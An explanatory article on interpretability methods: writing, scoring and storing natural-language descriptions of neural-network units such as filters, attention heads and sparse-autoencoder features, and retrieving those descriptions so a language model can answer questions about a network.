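# Retrieving stored descriptions of neural-network units to label them and to answer questions about a model

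## What the method does and what it is built from

Training sets the numbers inside a neural network but leaves no record of what each part is for. Interpretability is the field that tries to work this out. One of its methods is to write short descriptions of a network's parts, store them in a database and search them in ordinary language. A language model can then use the search results to label a part that nobody has described yet, or to answer questions about how the network behaves.

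*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) starts from the question of which filters in an image classifier respond to dogs, and what happens if someone amplifies them. The classifier is a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes such as dog, cat, ship and truck. Its 224 filters are pattern detectors that slide across the image. Answering the question takes five steps.

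1. Describe. Run the classifier over thousands of labelled images, measure how strongly each filter responds to each class, and put the result into words. Filter 81 in the last filter layer scores 0.92 for dog and 0.31 for cat, so its description names dog first.
2. Store. Put the description into a record, together with the filter's identifier, its statistics and the other filters that tend to respond along with it.
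3. Retrieve. Compare the request with the records and return the best matches. For "make this look like a dog", the system picked filters 81, 39 and 122.
4. Answer. Give those records to a language model, with instructions to rely on them and to quote their numbers exactly.
5. Check. Compare the numbers in the answer with the records, then multiply the outputs of the chosen filters and see whether the classifier's verdict changes to dog.

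### Units, activations and features

A unit is any single component of a model that gets its own description. In the dog classifier, the units are filters. In other models, they can be neurons, attention heads (the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another) or latent dimensions (the coordinates of an autoencoder's compressed representation of its input).

For each input, a unit produces a number called its activation, and a description mostly summarises the inputs that make this number large. A filter produces one number for each position in the image, and Chouman and colleagues average these into a single number. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) uses the 15 images that activate a neuron most, with the active regions marked. Those regions do not fully characterise what the neuron does in the wider network, and nearly every description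 in this field has the same limit.

Such summaries work well when a unit responds to one thing. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things, so a short label for it is either vague or leaves out most of what it does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the problem to limits on how a network can represent things and to superposition. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many concepts.

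This is why much of the work has moved from neurons to features. The approach assumes that a whole layer's activations, written as a list of numbers h, are roughly a sum of a few fixed directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …. Each direction φ is a feature, and its α measures how strongly it is present in the current input. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network. Its encoder turns h into a much longer list z, in which almost all entries are zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z. Standard training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term is the rebuilding error, the second penalises activity in z, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Each entry of z then serves as one unit.

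SAEs produce units without names, which adds to the demand for descriptions. In a poorly tuned SAE, up to 10–50% of the dictionary can consist of dead features, which activate extremely rarely or never and leave nothing to describe. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly than is common, as a structure that both predicts a concept and influences the model's behaviour. People call an SAE entry a feature whether or not a test has shown that it meets this definition.

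### Searching by meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image. The model that computes it gives similar meanings similar embeddings, so a request about puppies has an embedding close to that of a record that mentions only dogs. Semantic search embeds the request and ranks the stored documents by how close their embeddings are to the request's, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

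Semantic search works poorly with arbitrary identifiers. When a user asked Chouman and colleagues' system what dimension 63 of a face-image network encodes, the semantic part of the search also retrieved a stored question about dimension 64, which is similar in wording but useless as evidence. Exact match avoids this problem by looking up a unit by the identifier in the request. Hybrid retrieval combines semantic search with exact match, because people ask both "what does filter 81 do?" and "which filters respond to dogs?"

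Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching a store of documents and giving the results to a language model as the basis for its answer. Here the documents are the records of units.

### Changing a unit to see what it does

Descriptions and searches rely on observing a network as it runs. To learn whether a unit matters, researchers change its activation. Ablation sets the activation to zero or to its average value, which removes the unit's contribution. If the classifier can no longer recognise dogs after someone ablates the dog filters, it was using them. Amplification multiplies the activation by a factor, which ranged from 10 to 100 in Chouman and colleagues' main sweep on the classifier.

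Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of a direction in a model's activations while the model runs. Researchers have found a direction that can push a language model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that works may not be the only one and may not fully explain refusal, because the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

### Why the descriptions need a store

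Neuronpedia, a public platform for exploring the insides of AI models, offers a search over 50 million units. At ten seconds per description, one person would need almost sixteen years of nonstop reading to get through them all. Reading descriptions of the dog classifier's 224 filters is manageable, but repeating it for each new question would be tedious. Chouman and colleagues also complain that results of this kind tend to stay in the notebooks of the study that produced them.

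Asking a language model directly does not help. The dog filter is number 81 only because of how one network happened to be trained. If someone trains the same classifier again from a different random start, the dog filter, if there is one, will probably have a different number, and no book or web page mentions either version. In one test on the face-image network, Chouman and colleagues removed the unit records from the search and left only a set of prepared questions and answers. Factual accuracy was 0%. This is partly because the measure counts figures that match the retrieved records, but the result fits the point that a language model must be given facts about a particular network.

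A language model can also learn to describe its own features. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that, after a small amount of fine-tuning, a model does this better than another model does, even a more capable one. This is a serious alternative to stored records for language models, but it can't be used for the dog classifier, which does not produce text.

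One can also skip the descriptions and query the network itself. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), an AI agent looks for the feature that matches a given concept. It writes up to 64 test texts per request, sees which features they activate, revises its guesses and submits one feature, which the evaluator then tests by activation and steering. The agent does not have to rely on existing descriptions, but every question requires new runs of the network, and the agent sees only the features that its own texts activate.

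### From fixed word lists to searchable networks

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed the earliest predecessor of these systems, *Network Dissection*. They assembled a collection of images with labels for colours, materials, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each filter, they took the regions where it was most active and measured how much these overlapped with each concept. The best-matching concept became the filter's label if the overlap exceeded 4% of the combined area.

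They also tested whether single units are worth labelling by randomly rotating the activations of one layer, which mixes the units but loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so the individual filters carried meaning that random mixtures of them lacked. But a filter that responds to something outside the list of concepts gets no useful label. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises a harder objection, that overlap does not show whether removing the unit would change how the network handles the concept.

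*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes descriptions of units instead of choosing them from a fixed list. For each of about 20,000 units, three people described what the images that activated it most had in common. A model trained on their answers then described new units, and it could express concepts missing from earlier lists, such as grass near animals.

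A year later, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) applied the approach to text in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Most of the descriptions scored poorly, and OpenAI cautioned that even the high-scoring ones describe only correlations. The approach still spread, and Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, follow it from neurons to SAE features, where the procedure is almost unchanged. The language model that writes the descriptions is called the explainer model. In a recent prompt from *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), it receives text excerpts that strongly activate a feature and the words that the feature makes more or less likely in the output.

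Describing units, storing the descriptions and searching them are in everyday use for large models. Neuronpedia now stores more than five terabytes of activations, descriptions and other data, for models as large as Llama 3.3 70B. Users can search by the meaning of a description or by running their own text through a model, and they can use what they find to steer a model.

In January 2025, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues showed in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* that the search can work without written descriptions. SemanticLens collects the images that activate a neuron most, embeds them with CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space, and averages the embeddings into one vector per neuron. Users can then search these vectors directly with a typed phrase. Labels still come from a prepared list, and a neuron that is not close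 enough to any entry on the list gets no label.

Chouman and colleagues tested the whole chain in July 2026, on three small networks.

| Network | Units | Concepts in the descriptions | Parts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for face images | 512 latent dimensions | 40 facial attributes, such as smiling | Retrieval, answers, and edits to faces that people rated |
| Image classifier | 224 filters | 10 classes | Retrieval, answers, amplification and ablation |
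| GPT-2 small | 144 attention heads | 4 patterns of attention, such as looking at the previous word | Retrieval and interventions, but not full answers in conversation |

The descriptions in their records come from fixed templates, which turn measured statistics into sentences using a set vocabulary for each network, and not from an explainer model writing free text. This makes the system closer to Network Dissection than to the GPT-4 descriptions, so its results may not carry over to a store of free-text descriptions of millions of SAE features. The authors name SAE features and larger models as the next steps.

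### Three questions, and a fourth about causes

The dog request can go wrong in several places, and a good result in one says little about the others.

A description is faithful if it is true of the unit. Suppose filter 81 responds to brown fur, but its stored description says "dogs" because most of the brown fur in the images was on dogs. The description is then wrong, and careful searching or answering cannot correct it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) uses a strict test of faithfulness, in which a neuron must activate on all the texts that refer to the concept and on no others. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons had high error rates.

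A search can return the wrong units even if every record in the store is true. Testing whether it finds the right ones requires a gold set, which is a list, made beforehand, of the units that count as correct for a request.

Response faithfulness is whether an answer follows from what the search found. If the record gives filter 81 a score of 0.92 for dog, an answer that reports that score is faithful. If the answer adds that the filter works by detecting ears, it is no longer faithful, even if the claim is true, because the claim isn't in the record. An answer that accurately repeats a false record is still faithful.

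The second half of the user's request, about amplification, also requires causal faithfulness, which means that the units in the answer actually produce the behaviour. Only an intervention can establish this. Chouman and colleagues require that amplifying the units brings the behaviour about and that ablating them disrupts it. They learned early on that units can meet the other requirements without being causally faithful. Filter 81 responds to cats, and its record lists cat as a weaker association, so a simple search for filters associated with cats would return it. But it responds far more to dogs. When filters were chosen this way, the request "make this a cat", applied to a picture of a dog, sometimes raised the classifier's probability for dog.

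## Writing descriptions and scoring them before they are stored

Filter 81 got its dog label from one kind of evidence, how strongly it responded to each class. Language models provide more kinds of evidence, and the ones the store's builder chooses determine which questions the stored descriptions can be used to answer.

### Texts that activate the unit

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline that writes descriptions from activating examples. They ran 10 million tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) through a model and recorded when each SAE feature was active. For each feature, they gave an explainer model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. The explainer model then wrote a short interpretation. They estimated the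 cost at $200 per million features. At that rate, describing Neuronpedia's 50 million units would cost about $10,000.

A description made this way identifies the kind of text that activates the unit. How well it does so depends on the choice of excerpts. Given only the strongest examples, the explainer produced concise, specific descriptions that missed much of the feature's weaker activity. Given examples from every tenth of the range of strengths, it sometimes produced descriptions too broad to be useful. Descriptions based on random samples from a wide set covered more of the feature's behaviour but sometimes fit the strongest examples less well. Excerpts of 32 tokens are too short to reveal a feature that tracks something over several pages, and Paulo and colleagues left such features for later work.

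The choice of text also matters, because some features that seem dead on one collection activate on another. In an SAE with 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never activated on the first collection of text, but only 1% never activated on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data.

### Effects on the output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) adds two kinds of evidence about how a feature affects the model's output.

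The first is the list of tokens that the feature promotes. In its last step, a language model multiplies its internal state by a matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score for coming next. Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply the same step to the feature's direction v, computing W · LayerNorm(v), where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling. The explainer then describes the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. Computing the scores takes one matrix multiplication and no example texts. They show only approximately which words the feature favours, because the calculation skips all the layers between the feature and the output. The method works worse for features in early layers.

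The second is the effect of changing the feature. They ran 32 short random prompts through the model with the feature held at a high value and recorded which tokens' scores changed most on average. The resulting description covers how amplifying the unit changes the output, which is what a user who wants to steer the model will ask about.

The inputs that activate a feature can differ in topic from the outputs it promotes. One feature activates on text about competition in business and finance, and promotes words about war. Together, its inputs and outputs suggest trade wars and bidding wars, but a description of only one would leave out either war or business.

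To measure the difference, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each description two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. In the output test, the model under study continued open-ended prompts such as "I think" with the feature amplified, then with each of two random features amplified instead. A judge model had to pick the set of continuations that matched the description, so guessing would succeed one time in three.

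Descriptions from activating examples typically did better on the input test, and descriptions from output evidence did better on the output test, often by large margins (up to 15–30%). Combining all the evidence did best overall. On Gemma 2 2B, the combinations beat the best single method by 6–10% on both tests. The output test is noisy, and the input test is lenient because any positive difference counts as a pass. But the pattern held for neurons and SAE features in several models, so a store that people will use for steering should not rely on activating examples alone.

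Keeping the two descriptions as separate fields is probably best. Joining them unedited gave the best results on the output test, while giving all the raw evidence to one explainer was generally better on the input test. Asking a language model to merge the finished descriptions into one summary did worse than either. The output evidence, which takes little compute to collect, can also be used when there are no examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that Neuronpedia listed as dead and built prompts from their promoted and suppressed tokens. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream, the running state that each layer reads and adds to, but only 9.1% of those in the MLP layers, which process each token separately.

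### Weights and directions

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, derive descriptions from the weights, without a collection of texts or an explainer model. Their three-step method, WeightLens, works on transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs but imitate what a whole MLP layer does.

1. Compare the feature's input direction with the embedding of every token, and keep the tokens that match far better than the rest.
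2. Find features in earlier layers with unusually strong connections to this one, and add their tokens to the candidates.
3. Run each candidate through the model and keep only those that activate the feature.

The description lists the surviving words, reduced to their dictionary forms, which should activate the feature whatever the context. Many features have no such words. WeightLens found validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. A failure to find one is still worth recording, because Neuronpedia's descriptions of those features also tended to score poorly.

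For features that depend on context, the same paper introduces CircuitLens, which traces back through the attention heads to find the earlier words that contributed to an activation. It hides the rest of the excerpt from the explainer. One feature in Gemma 2 2B seemed to activate on unrelated things, but the tracing showed that the text had already mentioned each of them or referred to it with a word such as "this" or "former". Such a description can be used to answer what in the surrounding text made a unit active, but writing one requires both example texts and an explainer.

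In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a language model only the feature's direction. They add it to the model's internal state while the model reads a fixed request for an explanation, and they fine-tune the later layers to produce the right explanation. The best version, built on Gemma 3 27B with 48,000 training pairs, produced explanations that agreed with Neuronpedia's descriptions for 52.3% and 56.1% of features in two samples from the whole dictionary. In a sample of low-numbered features, which the SAE's training favours, the figure was 80.5%. Without fine-tuning, the same model reached at most 2.5%.

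A description can agree with the reference even when both are wrong. Neuronpedia's descriptions come from activating examples, and Meng and colleagues used the same kind of description for training. Their system therefore mostly learns to predict example-based descriptions, with much less computation for each new feature. Its descriptions are sometimes better than the reference. For a feature whose strongest token was always "forever", Neuronpedia's description was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model wrote "forever".

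The stored descriptions of similar units can also help an explainer label a new one.

### The form of a description

By default, a description is one sentence in ordinary English. This is easy to read and search, but the wording often changes when the description is regenerated. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) described the same features five times, each time from a different random sample of activating examples. One common method produced identical descriptions 12.2% of the time, and another never did. Two units in a store may therefore do the same thing even if their descriptions differ.

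Boggust and colleagues propose a small pattern language instead. It has three basic elements:

- `[:symbol color:]` matches exactly that word.
- `[:lexeme color:]` also matches its other forms, such as "colors" and "coloring".
- `[:field color:]` matches members of the category, such as "red" and "blue".

A description can put patterns in sequence, list them as alternatives or limit them to a given context. For example, the one for a feature that activates on times followed by "p.m." is `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`.

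These patterns were about as accurate as sentences on the usual scores, and their median length was 41 characters, against 55 and 139 for the two sentence methods. Repeated descriptions were identical more often, but still only 33.6% of the time. In one study, 24 AI experts read descriptions and wrote phrases that should activate each feature, plus one near miss that should not. They did as well or better with the patterns for 9 of 12 features. One participant who read a sentence about hours "in the 'p.m.' format" took it to mean any time in the evening and left out the "p.m." that the feature needed.

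Short patterns can mislead too. `[:field musician:]` describes a feature that activates on names such as Taylor Swift, but it wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would also activate it. Patterns are useful in a store mainly because software can compare and filter them, for example to list every feature tied to one exact word. The record should also keep a plain-sentence description for semantic search, because embedding models learn mostly from ordinary prose. The explainer in this method already writes one just before the pattern.

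Neither form describes polysemantic units well. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that writes several descriptions per unit. PRISM takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, embeds them, sorts them into five clusters by similarity and has a language model describe each cluster. It then measures how similar the five descriptions are, because low similarity suggests that the unit is polysemantic. OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly responding to a single thing, but it turned out to respond to quantities, indefinite articles and other things.

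To score each description, Kopf and colleagues generated ten texts to fit it and compared the unit's activations on those texts with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The score is the probability that a generated text activates the unit more than a random one does, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Units | Earlier method, one description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
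| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The last column favors PRISM because it compares the best of five PRISM descriptions with a single description from the earlier method. The average PRISM description is no better than the earlier ones, except on GPT-2 XL, where it is slightly better. Still, for neurons, at least one of the five often fits well, so it makes sense to score all five separately and store only those that pass. For SAE features, the table gives little reason to generate five. The number five is also arbitrary, and five descriptions will miss some of the meanings of a unit that has eight.

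The fourth form is a ranked list over a fixed vocabulary, as in the dog classifier. Chouman and colleagues keep the three strongest classes for each filter and the five strongest attributes for each dimension of the face network, with a strength for each. A negative strength means that the dimension's value falls when the attribute is present. Such lists are easy to produce and repeatable, and a search for cat filters can require "cat" to come first, which excludes filter 81. However, they can't include concepts outside the vocabulary.

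### Testing a vocabulary on known units

Chouman and colleagues ran into this limit with GPT-2 small. They first described its 144 attention heads with 48 concepts from surface language, such as noun, subject, punctuation and rare word. For each head and concept, they correlated the head's attention to each token with whether the token fitted the concept, using 3,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

They checked the results against 16 heads whose roles earlier researchers had worked out. Some are induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Others help complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Among these, the name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. A head counted as recovered if its main association matched its known role with a correlation above 0.30.

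The 48 concepts recovered only 3 of the 16 heads, and only because a surface pattern happened to coincide with each head's role. One name-mover head, for example, correlated with proper nouns. This is not very surprising, since attention heads use positions and relations between words, and a list of nouns and punctuation marks cannot express a relation such as "the word that came after this one last time".

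Chouman and colleagues then switched to four functional concepts: attention to the word an induction head would look for, the position of the name that completes the sentence, the previous token, and the current token. With these, they recovered 13 of the 16 heads.

The improvement is real, but 13 of 16 is not an independent test. The researchers chose the four concepts after the first attempt had failed, and took them from the same line of research that had established the heads' roles. They also measured the concepts partly on the repeated sequences and name sentences that such research uses. The result shows that the new vocabulary can express the known roles, which the old one mostly could not, but not how well the four concepts describe the other 128 heads. Chouman and colleagues present the change as a methodological lesson, not a finding.

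A small pilot is therefore worth running before describing every unit. Researchers can use the planned method to describe a dozen or more units whose roles are known from other work, then check whether the descriptions identify those roles. If they don't, researchers can change the vocabulary or the evidence. They should preferably use only half of the known units for these revisions and keep the other half for a final check. Chouman and colleagues did not keep units back in this way. The same pilot is useful for free-text descriptions, where the fault may lie in the choice of excerpts or in the prompt.

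### Predicting activations from a description

The usual way to score a description is to have a second language model, the scorer, predict the unit's activations from the description alone, and measure how accurate the predictions are. The test should use texts that the explainer did not see.

Simulation, the oldest version, comes from OpenAI's work on GPT-2 XL. The scorer takes the description and a text and predicts how active the unit will be at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation. Correlation ignores scale, so a scorer that predicts every activation at half its real strength still scores 1.

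Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token, so researchers tend to use few texts and include many of the strongest examples. Paulo and colleagues object that this neglects texts that don't activate the unit, which make up more than 99.99% of texts for an SAE feature.

In detection, the scorer reads the description and a whole text, then answers yes or no to whether the text activates the unit, instead of giving numbers. Because each text needs only one short answer, the test can include many more texts, both those that activate the unit and those that don't.

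Suppose a feature activates only on texts about guide dogs, and one explainer labels it "animals" while another labels it "guide dogs". A scorer tests each label on 100 activating texts and 100 random silent ones (all numbers here are invented). With "animals", it accepts 95 activating texts and 10 silent ones, because some silent texts mention horses or fish. With "guide dogs", it accepts 80 activating texts and no silent ones.

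| Invented example | "Animals" | "Guide dogs" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of activating texts accepted | 95% | 80% |
| Share of silent texts accepted | 10% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 90% |
| Precision in the test: share of accepted texts that activate the feature | 90% | 100% |
| Precision in ordinary text | about 1% | about 44% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating texts accepted and the share of silent texts rejected. The broad label, "animals", scores higher on this measure. The last row covers 100,000 ordinary texts, of which 100 activate the feature. Using "animals", the scorer accepts 95 of those 100, but it also accepts 10% of the other 99,900, or 9,990 texts, so 95 of the 10,085 accepted texts activate the feature. For "guide dogs", we assume that the scorer wrongly accepts one silent text in a thousand, an error rate that a test with 100 silent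 texts would usually miss. It then accepts about 180 texts, of which 80 activate the feature.

The broad label has high recall but very low precision, and a test with equal numbers of activating and silent texts hides the low precision. One remedy is to include silent texts that are hard to tell apart from the activating ones, such as texts about pet dogs. Another is to report recall and the false-acceptance rate separately, so readers can recalculate the precision for a realistic mix of texts.

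Fuzzing works like detection but checks individual tokens. The scorer sees texts with certain tokens marked and decides whether the right tokens are marked. Using both methods can show what a description is missing. If a feature activates on "return" only in texts about investment, the label "the word return" can score well on fuzzing because it identifies the right token. It will score worse on detection if the texts that don't activate the feature include phrases like "return home".

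*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median scores of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, similar to those of Paulo and colleagues. For a typical SAE feature, about a quarter of the scorer's decisions were wrong.

Paulo and colleagues also tried two scores that need no written answers. In embedding scoring, the description is used as a search query, and the score depends on whether texts that activate the unit rank above texts that don't. This is fast and uses the same method as semantic search, but it searches for texts rather than units. Surprisal scoring measures how much the description helps a language model predict the text. It agreed least with the other scores, and they think their version could be improved.

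### Scoring what the unit does

All of these scores are based on the texts that activate a unit. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. Its detection score was only 0.6. An accurate description of the feature's effect would score poorly on every test described so far.

Intervention scoring is for such cases. The model continues a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature changed. A scorer model then estimates how likely the description is, given each continuation. The score is the average of

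log p(description | changed text) − log p(description | normal text).

If the feature makes the model write about reputation, "words about reputation" becomes a more likely description after the intervention, and the score is positive. A very strong intervention can make almost any feature look interpretable, because the model repeats one word. Scores are therefore comparable only between interventions of equal strength. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by how far the model's predictions move from normal.

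Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine both sides in four measures.

- **Clarity:** whether texts that a language model writes from the description activate the unit more than ordinary texts do.
- **Responsiveness:** whether existing texts that contain the concept activate the unit more than those that don't.
- **Purity:** whether the unit's strong activations occur only on texts with the concept.
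- **Faithfulness:** whether changing the unit makes the model produce more of the concept.

The clarity and responsiveness scores both use A, the probability that a text with the concept activates the unit more than a text without it. Each score is |2A − 1|, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect separation. Because of the absolute value, a unit that is always less active on texts with the concept also scores 1, so the record should include whether the concept raises or lowers activation. Purity is average precision. Texts are ranked from strongest to weakest activation, precision is calculated at each text with the concept, and those values are averaged.

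Faithfulness compares R₀, the share of continuations that contain the concept when the unit is set to zero, with R_max, the highest such share at any tested strength. The score is (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀), or 0 if there is no increase. For example, if R₀ is 10% and R_max is 55%, the score is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. Because R_max is the highest of several shares, a unit with no real effect can score slightly above 0 by chance when there are few continuations.

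Comparing the scores helps to find what is wrong with a description. One feature responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the description was close enough to identify the right texts. Clarity was low because a language model asked to write about belts doesn't produce the phrase. A more exact description would fix this. Another feature's description captured its main concept, but low purity showed that the feature also responded to other things, so it needs several descriptions.

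A single score can also be misleading if the explainer has learned to exploit its weaknesses. The research lab Transluce published descriptions of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a system that writes several candidates for each neuron and keeps the one with the best simulation score. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' comparison, these descriptions did best on the input test. But Puri and colleagues found that many of them had low purity despite high simulation scores. In the top 10% by simulation score, clarity and responsiveness were barely higher than in the full sample, and purity was worse. They attribute this to the explainer's training, which used descriptions selected for their simulation scores. Researchers who use one score to choose among candidates should therefore report a different score for the descriptions they keep.

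The scorer can also be wrong. Puri and colleagues asked several models to rate how clearly texts expressed a concept and compared their ratings with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o mini, a common choice in this field, matched GPT-4o's ratings on 93.4% of the texts without the concept, but on only 44.8% of those that partly expressed it. The smallest model they tried, Llama 3.2 1B, gave a valid rating only 8.8% of the time. Current models should do better, so scores from 2024 are not directly comparable with today's. A label can also mislead despite good scores.

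### What to store with the description

A description is hard to judge or replace without its history. The table shows what could accompany the label "guide dogs" from the example above, again with invented details.

| Field | Invented entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Feature 4127, layer 12, with the exact versions of the model and the SAE | Retraining either one can give the number to a different feature |
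| Source data | 10 million tokens of web text; 40 excerpts, sampled at random from all activating ones | Shows which texts could have influenced the description |
| Evidence | The 40 excerpts and the 20 most promoted tokens | Lets a better explainer try again without rerunning the network |
| Explainer | Model name and version, full prompt | Separates changes in the unit from changes in wording |
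| Input scores | Detection: recall 80%, false acceptances 0 of 100; name of the scorer model | Allows precision to be recalculated for other mixes of text |
| Output scores | Not tested | Warns users who want to steer the model |
| Date | 5 December 2026 | Shows which descriptions are due for renewal |

Untested units must be marked "not tested" rather than given a score of zero, because a search that filters by score would otherwise treat them as failures.

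The record also needs the exact formula behind each number, or a link to the code. Chouman and colleagues define a filter's selectivity for a class as 1 − H(p) / log 10, where p is the filter's activity divided among the ten classes and H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly that activity is spread. As printed, this formula gives a filter the same value for every class, so it can't produce both the 0.92 for dog and the 0.31 for cat that they report for filter 81. The code must have computed something else, and anyone adding a new filter to that store would need to know which formula it used.

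## Building the index and retrieving from it

Some users search for a unit by number and others by concept, while others want the neighbours of a unit they have already found, or the settings for changing it. A description alone supports only searches by concept, so each record needs more fields.

### What goes into a record

Chouman and colleagues divide each record into six fields, according to the kinds of question they expected.

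| Field | Contents | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "Dimension 63", or a layer and a filter number | What does dimension 63 do? |
| Semantics | The unit's strongest concepts, with a strength for each | Which dimensions relate to smiling? |
| Relations | The ten units whose activations correlate most with this one's | What correlates with dimension 47? |
| Dynamics | Measurements such as variance and group membership | How much does dimension 63 vary? |
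| Guidance | Settings for an intervention | How do I make this face smile? |
| Attention-head properties | Where a head looks and what it copies (GPT-2 only) | Which heads copy earlier tokens? |

For the face network, the strength of a concept is a correlation. The researchers ran 1,000 face images through the network and averaged each dimension's values over all positions in the image. For dimension d and attribute a, they then calculated

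s(d, a) = corr(z_d, y_a),

where z_d contains the dimension's average value for each image, and y_a is 1 for images with the attribute and 0 for the rest. They ranked attributes by absolute value but kept the sign, because someone who wants to add a smile has to know in which direction to move the dimension.

For the image classifier, they started with μ(f, c), the average activation of filter f on images of class c, and turned the ten averages into shares:

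p(c) = μ(f, c) / Σ μ(f, c′).

They then calculated selectivity from these shares as 1 − H(p) / log 10, where H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c). A filter that responds equally to all ten classes scores 0, one that responds equally to only two scores 0.70, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. The share p(dog) can be used to rank filters for dogs, but selectivity can't, so a new store should keep both the shares and the selectivity score.

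The relations field is based on the correlation between two units' activations. Chouman and colleagues label a pair "synergistic" if the correlation is above 0.7, "antagonistic" if it is below −0.5, and "independent" otherwise. "Independent" is a poor choice of word, because the label covers pairs with a correlation of 0.69. The labels also describe only which units are active together, not which influence each other. In the face network, 73,243 of the 130,816 possible pairs have an absolute correlation above 0.7, so ten neighbours are a small sample of the dimensions strongly correlated with a typical one.

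The guidance field contains a default step for each kind of unit. For a face dimension, the step is twice the dimension's standard deviation. For a filter, it is multiplication by 1.5, far below the factors used in the tests. There is no natural way to scale an attention head's output up or down, so its record specifies a replacement for the output, such as zero or its average.

GPT-2's extra field contains each head's copying and induction scores, the shares of its attention that go to the previous token and to the first token, and the sizes of the weights that determine which tokens the head attends to and of those that determine what it outputs.

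### Several short documents per unit

Templates turn these fields into short English documents, and the search runs over the documents. Each face dimension has four:

- a summary, with the main attribute, its strength, the dimension's variance and its family (one of 20 groups of correlated dimensions)
- its role in generating a face, including how many strong correlations it has
- notes on redundancy, which list near-duplicates
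- a guide to changing it

A document can combine several fields. The summary, for example, covers identity, semantics and dynamics. Each filter has up to five documents, because some filters have a separate one for relations.

Splitting the record helps because an embedding has a fixed length, however much text it represents. Chouman and colleagues used a small embedding model that produces 384 numbers. If a single document covered lipstick, variance, correlations and editing instructions, its embedding would blend all of them and match a question about redundancy much less closely than a document about redundancy alone. Short documents also keep irrelevant text out of the language model's input. Because each sentence comes from a template, software can trace every number back to a field.

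The researchers also wrote the same statistics as running prose, which did much worse in their retrieval tests. But that prose refers to one unit as "dimension 0", "latent dimension number 0" and "the dimension indexed as 0", which makes pattern matching harder, and several numbers in the printed sample are cut off at the decimal point. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well carefully written prose would work.

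Some fields are better left out of the semantic search. On GPT-2, adding the identity and dynamics documents made the results worse, probably because a head's name and a list of measurements contain little information about its role. Both are still useful for looking up a known head and quoting figures. The embedding model also matters. When the researchers reworded queries about GPT-2, the rankings of heads for different wordings had an average correlation of 0.50 with the small embedding model and 0.85 with a much larger one.

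### Following a query through the system

The conversational version for the face network has four indices. The number of results from each depends on the type of question.

| Index | Documents | Results for a question about one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 2,048 | 12 |
| Prepared questions and answers | 144 | 4 |
| Interactions between dimensions | 2,607 | 2 |
| Narratives about families and patterns | 658 | 2 |

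With a single index, the 2,607 interaction documents could crowd out the rest. Separate quotas prevent this and can change with the question. For example, the system retrieves more prepared answers for "How do VAE latent spaces work?" (a VAE is the type of autoencoder this network uses) and more interaction documents for "What dimensions interact with 63?"

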